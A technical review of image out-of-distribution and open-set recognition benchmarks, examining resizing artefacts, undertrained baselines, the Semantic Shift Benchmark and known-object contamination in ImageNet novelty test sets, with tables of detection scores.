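| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% | 92.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 85.9% | 88.6% | 97.9% |

The smoothness score beat a trained classifier with MSP on the original files, but it was near or below chance on the corrected sets.

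The trained networks' scores fell much less, so they were not relying on the noise alone. The size of the drop varied by method. On LSUN, MSP fell by 3.2 points, while a detector trained without class labels to predict an image's rotation fell from 89.2% to 77.7%. This rotation detector scored higher than MSP on the original Tiny ImageNet files (90.5% to 88.3%) but lower on the corrected ImageNet set (83.2% to 87.4%). Among the networks trained with labels, the ranking stayed the same, but CSI's lead over the next best training method on LSUN shrank from 4.9 points to 1.9.

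The corrected sets use different photographs from the originals. The new LSUN images come from the LSUN training set, and the new ImageNet images come from 26 classes rather than 200. Some of the drop in the networks' scores may therefore come from the choice of images rather than the resizing.

Correct resizing leaves other shortcuts in place. The smoothness score uses an absolute value, so it catches images that are too smooth as well as too rough. It does well on house numbers, probably because they are plainer than CIFAR photographs. The cropped sets also have shortcuts. Ahmed and Courville found that most of the LSUN crops were patches of nearly uniform colour and texture, which a simple measure of edges could detect.

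### The same scenes resized four ways

A later experiment kept the photographs fixed and varied only the resizing. Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, shrank 10,000 LSUN test images with four interpolation methods and tested four detectors on each version. One was their own detector, AMP, which compares the input with random training images and checks whether the predictions agree. Another was Sastry and Oore's Gram-matrix detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the features. The figures are FPR@95 with CIFAR-10 as the known data:

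| Detector | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Gram matrices | 1.8% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 46.3% |
| AMP | 7.1% | 13.0% | 13.9% | 14.3% |

Nearest-neighbour resizing, which Anirudh and Thiagarajan consider the closest match to the original LSUN files, made the task easier for every detector. The Gram-matrix detector missed almost none of the novel images resized this way but nearly half of those resized more smoothly, and it fell from first place to last with two of the three smoother methods. Here too the resizing artefact changed the ranking, and a paper that used only nearest-neighbour resizing would have recommended a detector with little advantage over MSP on smoothly resized scenes.

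With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the Gram-matrix detector's performance again worsened the most. Its FPR@95 was 38.7% with nearest-neighbour resizing and between 76% and 78% with the other resizing methods. The energy score's FPR@95 rose from 52.4% to between 81% and 85%.

Even careful resizing may leave traces. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) studied whether networks can tell which collection a web photograph came from. Its experiment shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. A ConvNeXt V2 network identified the collection from these differences 88.5% of the time, compared with 84.2% from the photographs themselves. However, the differences also contain fine detail from the picture, and the networks had been trained to tell the collections apart, whereas an OOD detector never sees the novel collection in training.

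### Holding out classes instead

Ahmed and Courville had objected to the whole design a year before the CSI paper. They argued that nobody needs a system to tell one dataset from another. A deployed system should notice a new kind of object but tolerate a change of camera or image compression. Datasets differ in both respects, so a rising score may only mean that detectors are "getting better at distinguishing such idiosyncrasies".

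They argue that novelty depends on what the classifier is for. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is unusual for a system that labels scenes, but a system that labels objects should still recognise the bed. Their practical examples all involve new categories, such as a species missing from a wildlife app, a disease absent from a diagnostic tool's training data, or an unfamiliar vehicle in front of a self-driving car.

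A simple statistical model of the pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10 showed how little the existing tests required. The model contains no information about shapes or objects. Its average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve with novel images as positives, was 99.8% on resized LSUN, 99.2% on iSUN and 99.0% on resized Tiny ImageNet.

Ahmed and Courville proposed holding out one class of a dataset, training on the rest, testing whether the detector flags the missing class, and repeating this for every class. Researchers in open-set recognition already used held-out classes, but often with a single split. Ahmed and Courville prefer many splits because a single one can contain a bias that happens to help the detector. In ImageNet, for example, ringneck snakes are usually held in people's hands, and race cars are usually on race tracks.

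When the novel images came from held-out CIFAR-10 classes, the colour model's average precision fell from 99% to 11.2%, barely better than guessing. Part of the drop comes from a lower chance level, which equals the share of novel images. That share is about 50% when two whole datasets are compared and 10% when one class in ten is novel.

Trained classifiers did better, but not by much on the harder sets. The table, which gives average precision, includes STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten classes) and five groups of similar ImageNet classes.

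| Source of the held-out class | Chance | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| STL-10 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 22.3% |
| Hounds | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Cars | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Snakes | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Spiders | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Fungi | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% |

ODIN's advantage over MSP was at most three points. Ahmed and Courville did not tune ODIN on novel images, which may have limited its performance.

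A comparison in the ODIN paper supports the same conclusion. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and treated the other 20 as novel. MSP detected these held-out classes about as well as resized LSUN, with AUROCs of 76.6% and 77.5%. ODIN raised the LSUN figure to 91.8% but the held-out figure only to 77.8%. Liang and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the similarity between the held-out and training classes. They are probably right, but that also means most of ODIN's gain on LSUN came from differences between the CIFAR-100 and LSUN collections.

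Ahmed and Courville also tried to improve detection by training the classifier to predict an image's rotation in addition to its usual task. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average precision of MSP from 34.9% to 40.2%.

### Should a detector catch damaged images?

One defence of the resized sets is that a good detector should flag a noisy image, because a classifier may be unreliable on corrupted input whatever the image shows. Some researchers deliberately test whether detectors flag such input. Anirudh and Thiagarajan count heavily blurred ImageNet photographs as OOD, although their classes are all known. *TASTE* (2026) uses LSUN and iSUN to test detection of new classes, and separately uses a corrupted copy of CIFAR-10 to test detection of corruption.

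The resized sets can't support this defence, because in them noise and novelty always occur together:

| | No resizing noise | Resizing noise |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | CIFAR test images | none |
| New class | none | resized LSUN, iSUN |

A detector that flags everything in the right-hand column gets the same score as one that flags everything in the bottom row. Distinguishing the two detectors requires test images in all four cells and a separate result for each cell.

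The builder also has to decide whether a damaged image of a known class counts as novel. It does if the user wants an alarm for such images, and the test should then include several levels of damage, since very slight blur shouldn't trigger one. If the user wants the classifier to recognize the image despite the damage, it counts as known. Crude resizing is an odd choice of damage in either case, because a deployed system normally resizes every image with the same software, so known and novel inputs would both have the speckle.

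### Use of the resized sets since the audit

The correction spread slowly. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) described the artefacts and the corrected sets, but *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) still used the resized Tiny ImageNet and LSUN files.

Resized sets were still in use in 2026. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) lists LSUN-Resize and iSUN among six "standard far-OOD" sets for CIFAR. *Catalyst* (2026) includes the same two among its own six, and *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses resized LSUN and iSUN, the latter "following prior works". The names match the 2017 files, but that doesn't establish how each group resized its copy.

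The results in *DAVIS* give an idea of how much these sets affect a headline figure. The method adds information about the spread and peaks of the network's activations to its features. These are the FPR@95 figures for its best CIFAR-10 version on a DenseNet, next to those of CADRef, the strongest earlier detector in the comparison:

| Novel set | DAVIS | CADRef |
|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 1.6% | 4.3% |
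| LSUN-Resize | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| LSUN-Crop | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| SVHN | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| Textures | 9.6% | 17.5% |
| Places365 | 29.8% | 32.7% |
| Average of all six | 8.3% | 11.6% |
| Average without iSUN and LSUN-Resize | 11.7% | 15.4% |

Leaving out the two resized sets raises both averages by more than three points, but DAVIS keeps its lead. In this comparison, the resized sets make the problem look closer to solved, but they don't create DAVIS's improvement. iSUN, LSUN and Places365 all consist of scenes, yet the detector misses about 18 times as many images from Places365. Resizing noise may explain part of that gap. Some of it may also come from objects from the known classes appearing in the Places365 photographs, since *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* removes 1,305 far-OOD images because they overlap with the known classes.

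Hassan and colleagues choose their main setting using known images with added random pixel noise, rather than novel images. This is fairer than using the test sets, but it favours settings that respond to noise, which could help on crudely resized images.

Other recent papers have dropped the resized LSUN and iSUN sets. *Exploiting Local Flatness* follows the OpenOOD selection, and *TriScore* (2026) uses the same far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10. In *TriScore*, ODIN has a lower AUROC than MSP on Tiny ImageNet (81.0% against 88.6%) and Places365 (83.9% against 89.4%), the reverse of the 2017 ranking. The test images can't be the only reason for the reversal, because *TriScore* also uses a different network, and ODIN still beats MSP on Places365 in *DAVIS*.

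## Open-set recognition on small image sets, and the role of classifier accuracy

Ahmed and Courville wanted tests that hold out classes from a single dataset, and open-set recognition already had a suite of them. Scores on most of that suite are now close to the maximum. For several years, papers also compared their methods with a badly undertrained baseline, which made the methods look much better than they were.

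### The standard suite

Lawrence Neal and colleagues set up the suite in 2018. For each test, researchers average the AUROC over five splits of the classes into known and unknown. The table gives MSP's AUROC from Neal's paper and the highest AUROC among the 34 methods in Sun and Dong's survey. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) reprints the MSP figures.

| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | MSP, 2018 | Highest by 2023 |
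|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | 4 | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6 | 4 | 88.6% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 67.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 10 from CIFAR-100 | 81.6% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 50 from CIFAR-100 | 80.5% | 99.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.7% | 95.2% |

MNIST was close to saturation from the start. When Vaze and colleagues ran four methods on it, each method's AUROC varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.3 points, while MSP is only 2.2 points below a perfect score. By 2023 the two CIFAR+ tests and SVHN also left little room for improvement. Sun and Dong describe recent results as "nearly saturated" and call for larger and harder datasets.

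TinyImageNet stayed difficult for longer than the other image sets. Its three highest scores in the survey, from 94.3% to 95.2%, all come from vision transformers, and one of those methods also trains on the unlabelled test images.

Another weakness of the CIFAR+ tests is that the images to be rejected come from a different collection. A network might learn airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, then have to reject bees, porcupines and babies. Vaze and colleagues doubt that it needs any notion of a new class to do this, since low-level differences between the images could be enough.

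### A baseline trained for 30 epochs

The MSP figures in the table come from networks that Neal's group trained for only 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, according to its public code. Later papers copied the figures. Vaze and colleagues retrained the plain classifier on TinyImageNet with standard techniques, adding them one at a time:

| Training and scoring | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
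|---|---|---|
| Copied baseline (30 epochs, MSP) | – | 57.7% |
| 100 epochs | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Maximum logit instead of MSP | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random changes to the training images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradual increase of the learning rate at the start | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |

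Label smoothing means training towards targets that give the wrong classes a little probability. The switch to maximum logit was meant to improve the detection of unknown classes, but it added only 0.7 points. Nearly all of the 25.3-point rise came from the other steps, which are ordinary ways to train a more accurate classifier. Nearly half of the rise came from the first step, which was mostly longer training.

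They then retrained two specialised methods in the same way. OSRCI, the method from Neal's paper, generates images that resemble the known classes but don't belong to them, and uses these as examples of the unknown. ARPL+CS, one of the two best earlier methods, learns a point for each class that represents everything outside that class, and also trains on generated samples that are hard to classify.

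| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, copied figures | 67.7% | 57.7% | 79.0% |
| OSRCI, original | 69.9% | 58.6% | 80.8% |
| ARPL+CS, original | 91.0% | 78.2% | 93.0% |
| OSRCI, retrained | 87.2% | 62.6% | 86.6% |
| ARPL+CS, retrained | 93.9% | 82.5% | 94.5% |
| MSP, retrained | 90.1% | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| Maximum logit, retrained | 93.6% | 83.0% | 94.6% |

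Retrained ARPL+CS and the plain classifier with maximum logit differ by an average of 0.03 points. OSRCI had beaten the copied baseline on all six tests, but after retraining it did worse than MSP on every one.

A comparison with a copied baseline mixes two effects:

reported gain = gain from the new method + gain from better training.

On TinyImageNet, ARPL+CS led the copied baseline by 20.5 points. Vaze and colleagues trained the baseline for 100 epochs with the settings from the ARPL+CS paper, which cut the lead to 9.3 points. When both methods had their best training, the lead disappeared. ARPL+CS therefore helped a poorly trained network, but good training gave the same benefit with less computation. Readers could not have worked this out from the original papers, because many did not report accuracy on the known classes.

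OpenHybrid, which adds a model of the density of the features, still outperforms the plain classifier on CIFAR-10, with a published AUROC of 95.0% compared with 93.6%. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce OpenHybrid's results with their shorter training.

A later comparison by Wang, Vaze and Han, two of whom worked on the original study, also found some advantage for ARPL+CS. It used a larger network (ResNet-18) and averaged five runs. Over CIFAR-10, the two CIFAR+ tests and TinyImageNet, ARPL+CS had an average AUROC of 92.3% and the plain classifier 90.3%, both with maximum logit. On CIFAR+50, the two were equally accurate on known classes, but ARPL+CS had an AUROC of 94.7% against 91.8%. The two-point lead across the four tests may be real, but with the copied baseline it had been 18.5 points.

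### Does accuracy cause better detection?

Vaze and colleagues trained MSP, ARPL and ARPL+CS on the suite and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC. That figure pools different datasets. MNIST is easy to classify and its unknown digits are easy to detect, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects, so some of the correlation reflects differences in difficulty between the datasets.

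The steps in the TinyImageNet table are better evidence because they hold the dataset fixed, and there the correlation is 0.93. But accuracy does not explain all of the improvement in AUROC. Between the second row of new results (maximum logit) and the last row before label smoothing, accuracy rose by 18.2 points and AUROC by 8.8, or about half a point of AUROC per point of accuracy. Label smoothing then raised AUROC by another 4.6 points, while accuracy rose by only 1.7.

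Their theoretical explanation relies on calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(ŷ = y | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1,

where ŷ is the predicted label and y the true one. Among images that receive 70% confidence, for example, 70% of the labels should be correct. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, produces a calibrated classifier if training reaches the minimum with unlimited data. A classifier that makes fewer errors on test images is probably closer to this minimum, and so probably better calibrated. If low confidence then signals a new class, the more accurate classifier should be the better detector.

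The argument's weak point is the step from known to new classes. Calibration concerns only known inputs, so a perfectly calibrated classifier can still give every image of a new class, such as refrigerators, 99% confidence. Calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its MSP has an AUROC of 50%.

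Vaze and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the length of the feature vector z. If the true class is c, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −f_c + log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)), with f_k = w_k·z.

A longer feature vector z widens the gaps between the logits, which lowers the loss on images the network classifies correctly but raises it on images it tends to get wrong, so training keeps z short for those images. On CIFAR-10, the features of known and unknown classes started at similar lengths, but those of the known classes grew much more during training. This would explain why maximum logit, which depends on the length of z, beats MSP by 3.5 points on the retrained CIFAR-10 networks.

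In a larger experiment, Vaze and colleagues took published networks that classify the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and tested them on 1,000 "hard" unknown classes, which are similar to the known ones, and 1,000 "easy" ones. Across different network designs, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the hard classes and 0.63 on the easy ones. A linear relation with accuracy therefore accounts for about 77% of the variation in AUROC on the hard classes and about 40% on the easy ones.

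Within the ResNet family, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. But larger ResNets tend to be more accurate, so a comparison within the family can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of size. The weaker correlations across designs suggest that design also matters, a factor missing from the calibration argument. One vision transformer departed from the trend, but its pretraining data included some of the unknown classes.

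Accuracy can even rise while detection gets worse. Jia, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation*, trained seven networks on TinyImageNet with two ways of combining training images. CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and Mixup blends two whole images. Both raised accuracy and lowered AUROC on every network. Three of the seven are shown here, with accuracy first and AUROC second:

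| Network | Ordinary training | CutMix | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.2% / 83.8% | 87.4% / 83.4% | 86.6% / 83.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 84.3% / 82.8% | 87.4% / 81.0% | 86.8% / 82.6% |
| VGG-16 | 80.9% / 80.8% | 84.3% / 75.0% | 83.1% / 75.8% |

Jia and colleagues found that CutMix shortens the feature vectors and lowers the logits, which narrows the gap between known and unknown classes. That fits the explanation based on feature length. Changes to single images, such as masking out a patch, improved both accuracy and AUROC. Mixup is not always harmful, though. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18, it left the average AUROC on the four open-set tests almost unchanged, at 90.7% against 90.3% without it.

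Other comparisons also give mixed results. Sun and Dong find that more accurate methods generally detect novel inputs better, but with many exceptions. On TinyImageNet, one method in their survey has 43.0% accuracy and 74.8% AUROC, while another has 77.4% accuracy and 71.5% AUROC. Wang and colleagues report that detection improves with accuracy on small datasets but worsens with it on large ones, although they compared only a few training methods. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that accuracy and detection appear to be linked for classifiers that match images to text, but not for object detectors. The object detector that did best on known classes was the worst at recognising unknown ones.

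### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues also built a replacement for the small suite, the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB). It has one large test based on ImageNet and three with closely related classes of birds, cars and aircraft. A classifier trained on 100 bird species has a fair chance to learn what separates species, whereas one trained on four CIFAR-10 classes has little basis for judging what should count as a new class.

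The ImageNet test uses the classes of ImageNet-1K as known classes and takes its unknown classes from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of the full collection with about 11,000 categories. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, with "elephant" below "mammal". For each candidate class, Vaze and colleagues added up the number of steps in the tree to each of the 1,000 known classes. They used these totals to choose 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard unknown classes.

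Ranking candidate classes by the sum of their distances to the known classes can miss a close match. Suppose there are three known classes. Candidate A is 2 steps from one of them and 14 from each of the other two, for a total of 30. Candidate B is 8 steps from each, for a total of 24. The method ranks B as harder, although A is much closer to one known class than B is to any. Some images in the ImageNet splits also contain known objects, so the labels "easy" and "hard" are only approximate.

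For birds, the difficulty of an unknown species depends on its similarity to the most similar known species. The CUB dataset records 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues listed how often each attribute occurs in each species, scaled each list to a vector of length one, and measured similarity by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. With three attributes, a known species might have the list (0.8, 0.6, 0). An unknown species with (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a similarity of 0.96 to it, and one with (0, 0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of only 0.36. They drew a million random sets of 100 known species and kept the set that gave the hardest unknown species. They then split the 100 unknown species into easy, medium and hard groups.

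The car and aircraft tests use class names and hierarchies instead of attributes:

| Difficulty | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Same make as a known class, different model | Different manufacturer from every known class |
| Medium | Same make and model, different body type | Same manufacturer, different family |
| Hard | Same make, model and type, different year | Same family, different variant |

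Published results usually combine medium and hard into one "hard" split. Vaze and colleagues consider the difficulty levels for cars the most troublesome to define, because a class name may be a poor guide to how a car looks. For example, a car model may look almost the same from one year to the next.

They tested a plain ResNet-50 with maximum logit against ARPL, since ARPL+CS needed too much computing power. The figures are AUROC:

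| Dataset | Plain, easy | Plain, hard | ARPL, easy | ARPL, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 75.5% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.0% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet | 78.7% | 72.8% | 79.3% | 74.0% |

On cars, Wang and colleagues later reported AUROCs of 94.0% and 82.2% on the easy and hard splits for the plain classifier, and 94.8% and 83.6% for ARPL+CS. Unlike most of the small suite, the hard splits leave plenty of room for improvement. The bird results show again that accuracy doesn't determine detection performance. The plain classifier and ARPL have almost the same accuracy on birds (86.2% and 85.9%), yet their AUROCs on the easy split differ by 4.8 points.

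### Why counting classes says little about difficulty

Before the SSB, researchers described the difficulty of an open-set test by its "openness". *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) still uses the measure. With K known and U unknown classes, the formula comes to

openness = 1 − √(2K / (2K + U)).

It is zero when there are no unknown classes and rises as their number grows. It takes no account of what the classes are. The next table sets openness beside the AUROC of Vaze and colleagues' plain classifiers:

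| Test | Openness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR+10 | 33% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR+50 | 63% | 96.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 57% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet, easy | 18% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet, hard | 18% | 72.8% |

CIFAR+50 has the highest openness of these tests and one of the highest scores. The tests also differ in their known classes, so Vaze and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on ImageNet. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness from 18% to 59% but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Moving from the easy to the hard split lowered AUROC by five to six points without changing openness.

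### Newer methods and run-to-run variation

In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained each method three times on birds, cars and aircraft, so gains on the SSB can be compared with the variation between training runs. Their method, SmoothOP, applies more label smoothing to images that the network already classifies clearly. They added it to four existing methods, including their group's earlier *SphOR* (2025), which clusters each class's features on a sphere and trains with Mixup.

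The table gives AUROC with MSP as the score, plus or minus the standard deviation over three runs. The last column gives earlier figures for a plain classifier that uses maximum logit as the score. The figure for cars comes from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Vaze and colleagues.

| Test | Plain, 2026 | SphOR | SphOR with SmoothOP | Plain, earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, easy | 73.2 ± 1.3 | 80.8 ± 0.9 | 81.8 ± 0.6 | 88.3 |
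| Birds, hard | 68.4 ± 0.2 | 72.2 ± 0.2 | 72.6 ± 0.4 | 79.3 |
| Aircraft, easy | 76.9 ± 0.6 | 84.4 ± 0.5 | 84.6 ± 0.4 | 90.7 |
| Aircraft, hard | 75.1 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.4 | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 82.3 |
| Cars, easy | 87.5 ± 0.3 | 90.3 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.1 | 94.0 |
| Cars, hard | 79.5 ± 0.4 | 81.4 ± 1.0 | 81.6 ± 0.4 | 82.2 |

SmoothOP changes SphOR's AUROC by between −0.1 and +1.1 points. With three runs per version, the standard error of the difference is √((s₁² + s₂²)/3), where s₁ and s₂ are the two versions' standard deviations. Five of the six changes are smaller than twice this error. The sixth, on easy cars, is larger but still not significant at the usual 5% level with so few runs. Both versions used the same random seeds, so a paired test might detect smaller effects. Across all four methods, AUROC with MSP rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, which suggests a small benefit, though three runs are too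 few to measure it precisely. The advertised gains of "up to 4.7%" are relative. The largest is a three-point rise in OSCR, from 64.5% to 67.5%.

SphOR beats the plain classifier in the same paper by 1.9 to 7.6 points, more than the variation between runs would explain. But that classifier is far weaker than earlier plain classifiers, which beat every combination of method and score in the 2026 paper on all six tests.

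The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Vaze and colleagues trained on images 448 pixels wide for 600 epochs, while Bahavan and colleagues used 224 pixels and 200 epochs. Small images lose the details that distinguish one bird from another, so the lower scores don't show that SphOR is a worse method. The 2026 results show that SphOR improves on a plain baseline, but not whether it would still outperform a plain classifier trained with the larger images and longer schedule.

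Changing the network has brought larger gains than most changes of method. In Sun and Dong's survey, a vision transformer with ordinary softmax scores reaches 95.3% on easy birds and 85.0% on hard ones, and the best specialised transformer scores 1.2 and 4.1 points higher. The softmax transformer's accuracy on birds is 95.0%, compared with 86.2% for Vaze and colleagues' ResNet-50. On aircraft, it does worse than the ResNet-50 in both accuracy (89.8% against 91.7%) and overall AUROC (82.8% against 85.8%). The survey's tables list the type of network but not its pretraining data, which could matter a great deal. Vaze and colleagues avoided ImageNet pretraining for the bird, car and aircraft tests because ImageNet includes some of the same classes.

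## Known objects in the ImageNet test sets for novelty

Vaze and colleagues chose the SSB's unknown ImageNet classes by their position in WordNet, but a photograph from an unknown class can also contain objects from known classes. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected samples from eleven test sets that researchers use with ImageNet-1K. All eleven contained objects from the 1,000 known classes, and in three, more than half of the images did. If a detector accepts such an image because it recognises the known object, it is correct, but the benchmark counts a false positive. Contamination therefore mostly makes detectors look worse than they are.

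### The audit

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked at 400 random images from each test set and excluded unclear cases from the percentages. They counted an image as known if it showed an object from any ImageNet-1K class, even in the background.

| Test set | Contents | Images with a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | wildlife, including fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the known ones | 53.4% |
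| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the known ones | 41.6% |
| COOD | other ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 360 classes from an earlier version of ImageNet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 surface patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that misled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs, selected by people | 4.9% |
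| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the larger figures are accurate to about five points either way.

Some classes in the test sets for novelty overlap in meaning with known classes. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". The largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly coincides with the known class "mushroom", and SSB-hard treats the rainbow lorikeet as novel although "lorikeet" is a known class. Other images belong to a new class but also show a known object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a plate next to a table knife. In Textures, many "striped" images show zebras.

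Filtering by class name removes only some of the known objects. Wang, Li and colleagues had already removed "honeycombed" and three other patterns from Textures because they match known classes, but about 20% of the remaining images still showed known objects. ImageNet-21K is especially hard to filter because its classes come from every level of the WordNet tree, so a candidate class can be above or below a known one. Checking the tree still misses some overlaps. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, but its pictures mostly show German shepherds, which are a known class.

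### How a better classifier loses points

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the effect with a vision transformer and a weaker ResNet-50. Both use MSP as the detector, and both have a 95% threshold at a confidence of 38%. One test photograph shows a desert road, empty except for a pole, which is a known class. The transformer assigns high confidence to the pole class, so its detector accepts the image and the benchmark records an error. The ResNet-50 assigns every class a confidence below 38%, so its detector rejects the image and the benchmark counts the rejection as correct.

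Another photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not among the known classes, with oranges in the background. The transformer correctly identifies the oranges, which again counts as an error. The ResNet-50 misclassifies the bat as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that its detector rejects the image, which counts as a success.

The flying fox also shows that people can disagree about what counts as a known image. Someone using a wildlife app would rather hear that the animal is unfamiliar than get the answer "orange" for the fruit behind it, so the ResNet-50's rejection is the better outcome for that user. A hayfield is a clearer case, since a classifier with a class for hay has no reason to reject one. The audit's percentages include both kinds of image, so the share wrongly counted as novel for every purpose is smaller than the table suggests.

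### Before and after cleaning

To measure the effect on scores, Bitterwolf and colleagues computed FPR@95 on the original samples and again after removing the images with known objects and the unclear ones. These are the results for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K:

| Test set | MSP, original | MSP, cleaned | Mahalanobis, original | Mahalanobis, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 39.9% | 58.3% | 32.0% |
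| Species | 66.2% | 40.7% | 49.5% | 16.3% |

Both detectors do much better on the cleaned Places images. They looked almost equal on the original images, 1.2 points apart, but Mahalanobis leads by 7.9 points on the cleaned ones.

The Species sample had no unclear images, so the percentages can be turned back into counts:

| Species images | Total | Accepted by MSP | Accepted by Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
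| With a known object | 228 | 195 | 170 |
| Without one | 172 | 70 | 28 |
| All | 400 | 265 | 198 |

Of the Mahalanobis detector's 198 "false positives", 170 (86%) contained a known object. Contamination also added to the detector's advantage over MSP. The detector made 67 fewer errors than MSP on the original sample, but 25 of those 67 came from rejecting images with a known object. The benchmark counted these rejections as successes, although they were mistakes by the audit's definition.

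### What a perfect detector would score

Let p be the share of test images with a known object, a the share of those images that the detector accepts, and F its FPR@95 on the images that really are novel. Then

measured FPR@95 = p·a + (1 − p)·F.

A perfect detector accepts no novel images, so F = 0. If test images with known objects scored like ordinary known images, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images would also accept 95% of these. The perfect detector's measured FPR@95 would then be 0.95p, where p is the share of test images that contain known objects. For Places, that is 0.95 × 59.5%, or 56.5%.

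The Species counts already cast doubt on that assumption, since MSP accepted 86% of the images with known objects and Mahalanobis only 75%. Newer results contradict it outright. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L with 21 detectors on the full test sets and on the cleaned samples from the 2023 audit. The table gives the best FPR@95 for each:

| Test set | 0.95p | EVA02-L, full set | EVA02-L, cleaned sample | Upper limit on a |
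|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 56.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 36% |
| Species | 54.2% | 40.2% | 15.1% | 59% |
| SSB-hard | 39.5% | 33.1% | 24.0% | 46% |

All three full-set results are below the score of the supposedly perfect detector. The last column follows from the formula. No detector did better than 9.2% on the cleaned Places images, so the one that scored 25.3% on the full set must have an F of at least 9.2%. Its a is therefore at most (25.3 − 0.405 × 9.2)/0.595, or about 36%. This means it rejected at least about 64% of the Places images that contain known objects, compared with 5% of ordinary known images.

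The limits are approximate because the cleaned sets have only 153 to 208 images, and the share of known objects in the 10,000 images of the 2026 Species test may differ from the audited share. Sampling error in the audit could account for most of the 6.4-point gap between 39.5% and 33.1% on SSB-hard, but not for the 31-point gap on Places.

AUROC leads to the same conclusion. If the contaminated Places images scored like ordinary known images, no detector could have an AUROC above about 70%, because it would do no better than chance on 59.5% of the Places images. EVA02-L reached 94.6%. Even if it ranked every truly novel image below every ordinary known image, it would still have to rank contaminated images below ordinary known ones about 91% of the time to reach that AUROC.

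On a test set this contaminated, a lower FPR@95 doesn't always mean a better detector, because a detector can score below 0.95p by rejecting known objects that the audit's definition requires it to accept. A detector that followed the definition perfectly, and treated images of these objects like any other known images, would score 56.5% on Places. It would look far worse than EVA02-L and only 8 points better than the best ResNet-50 result, 64.9%.

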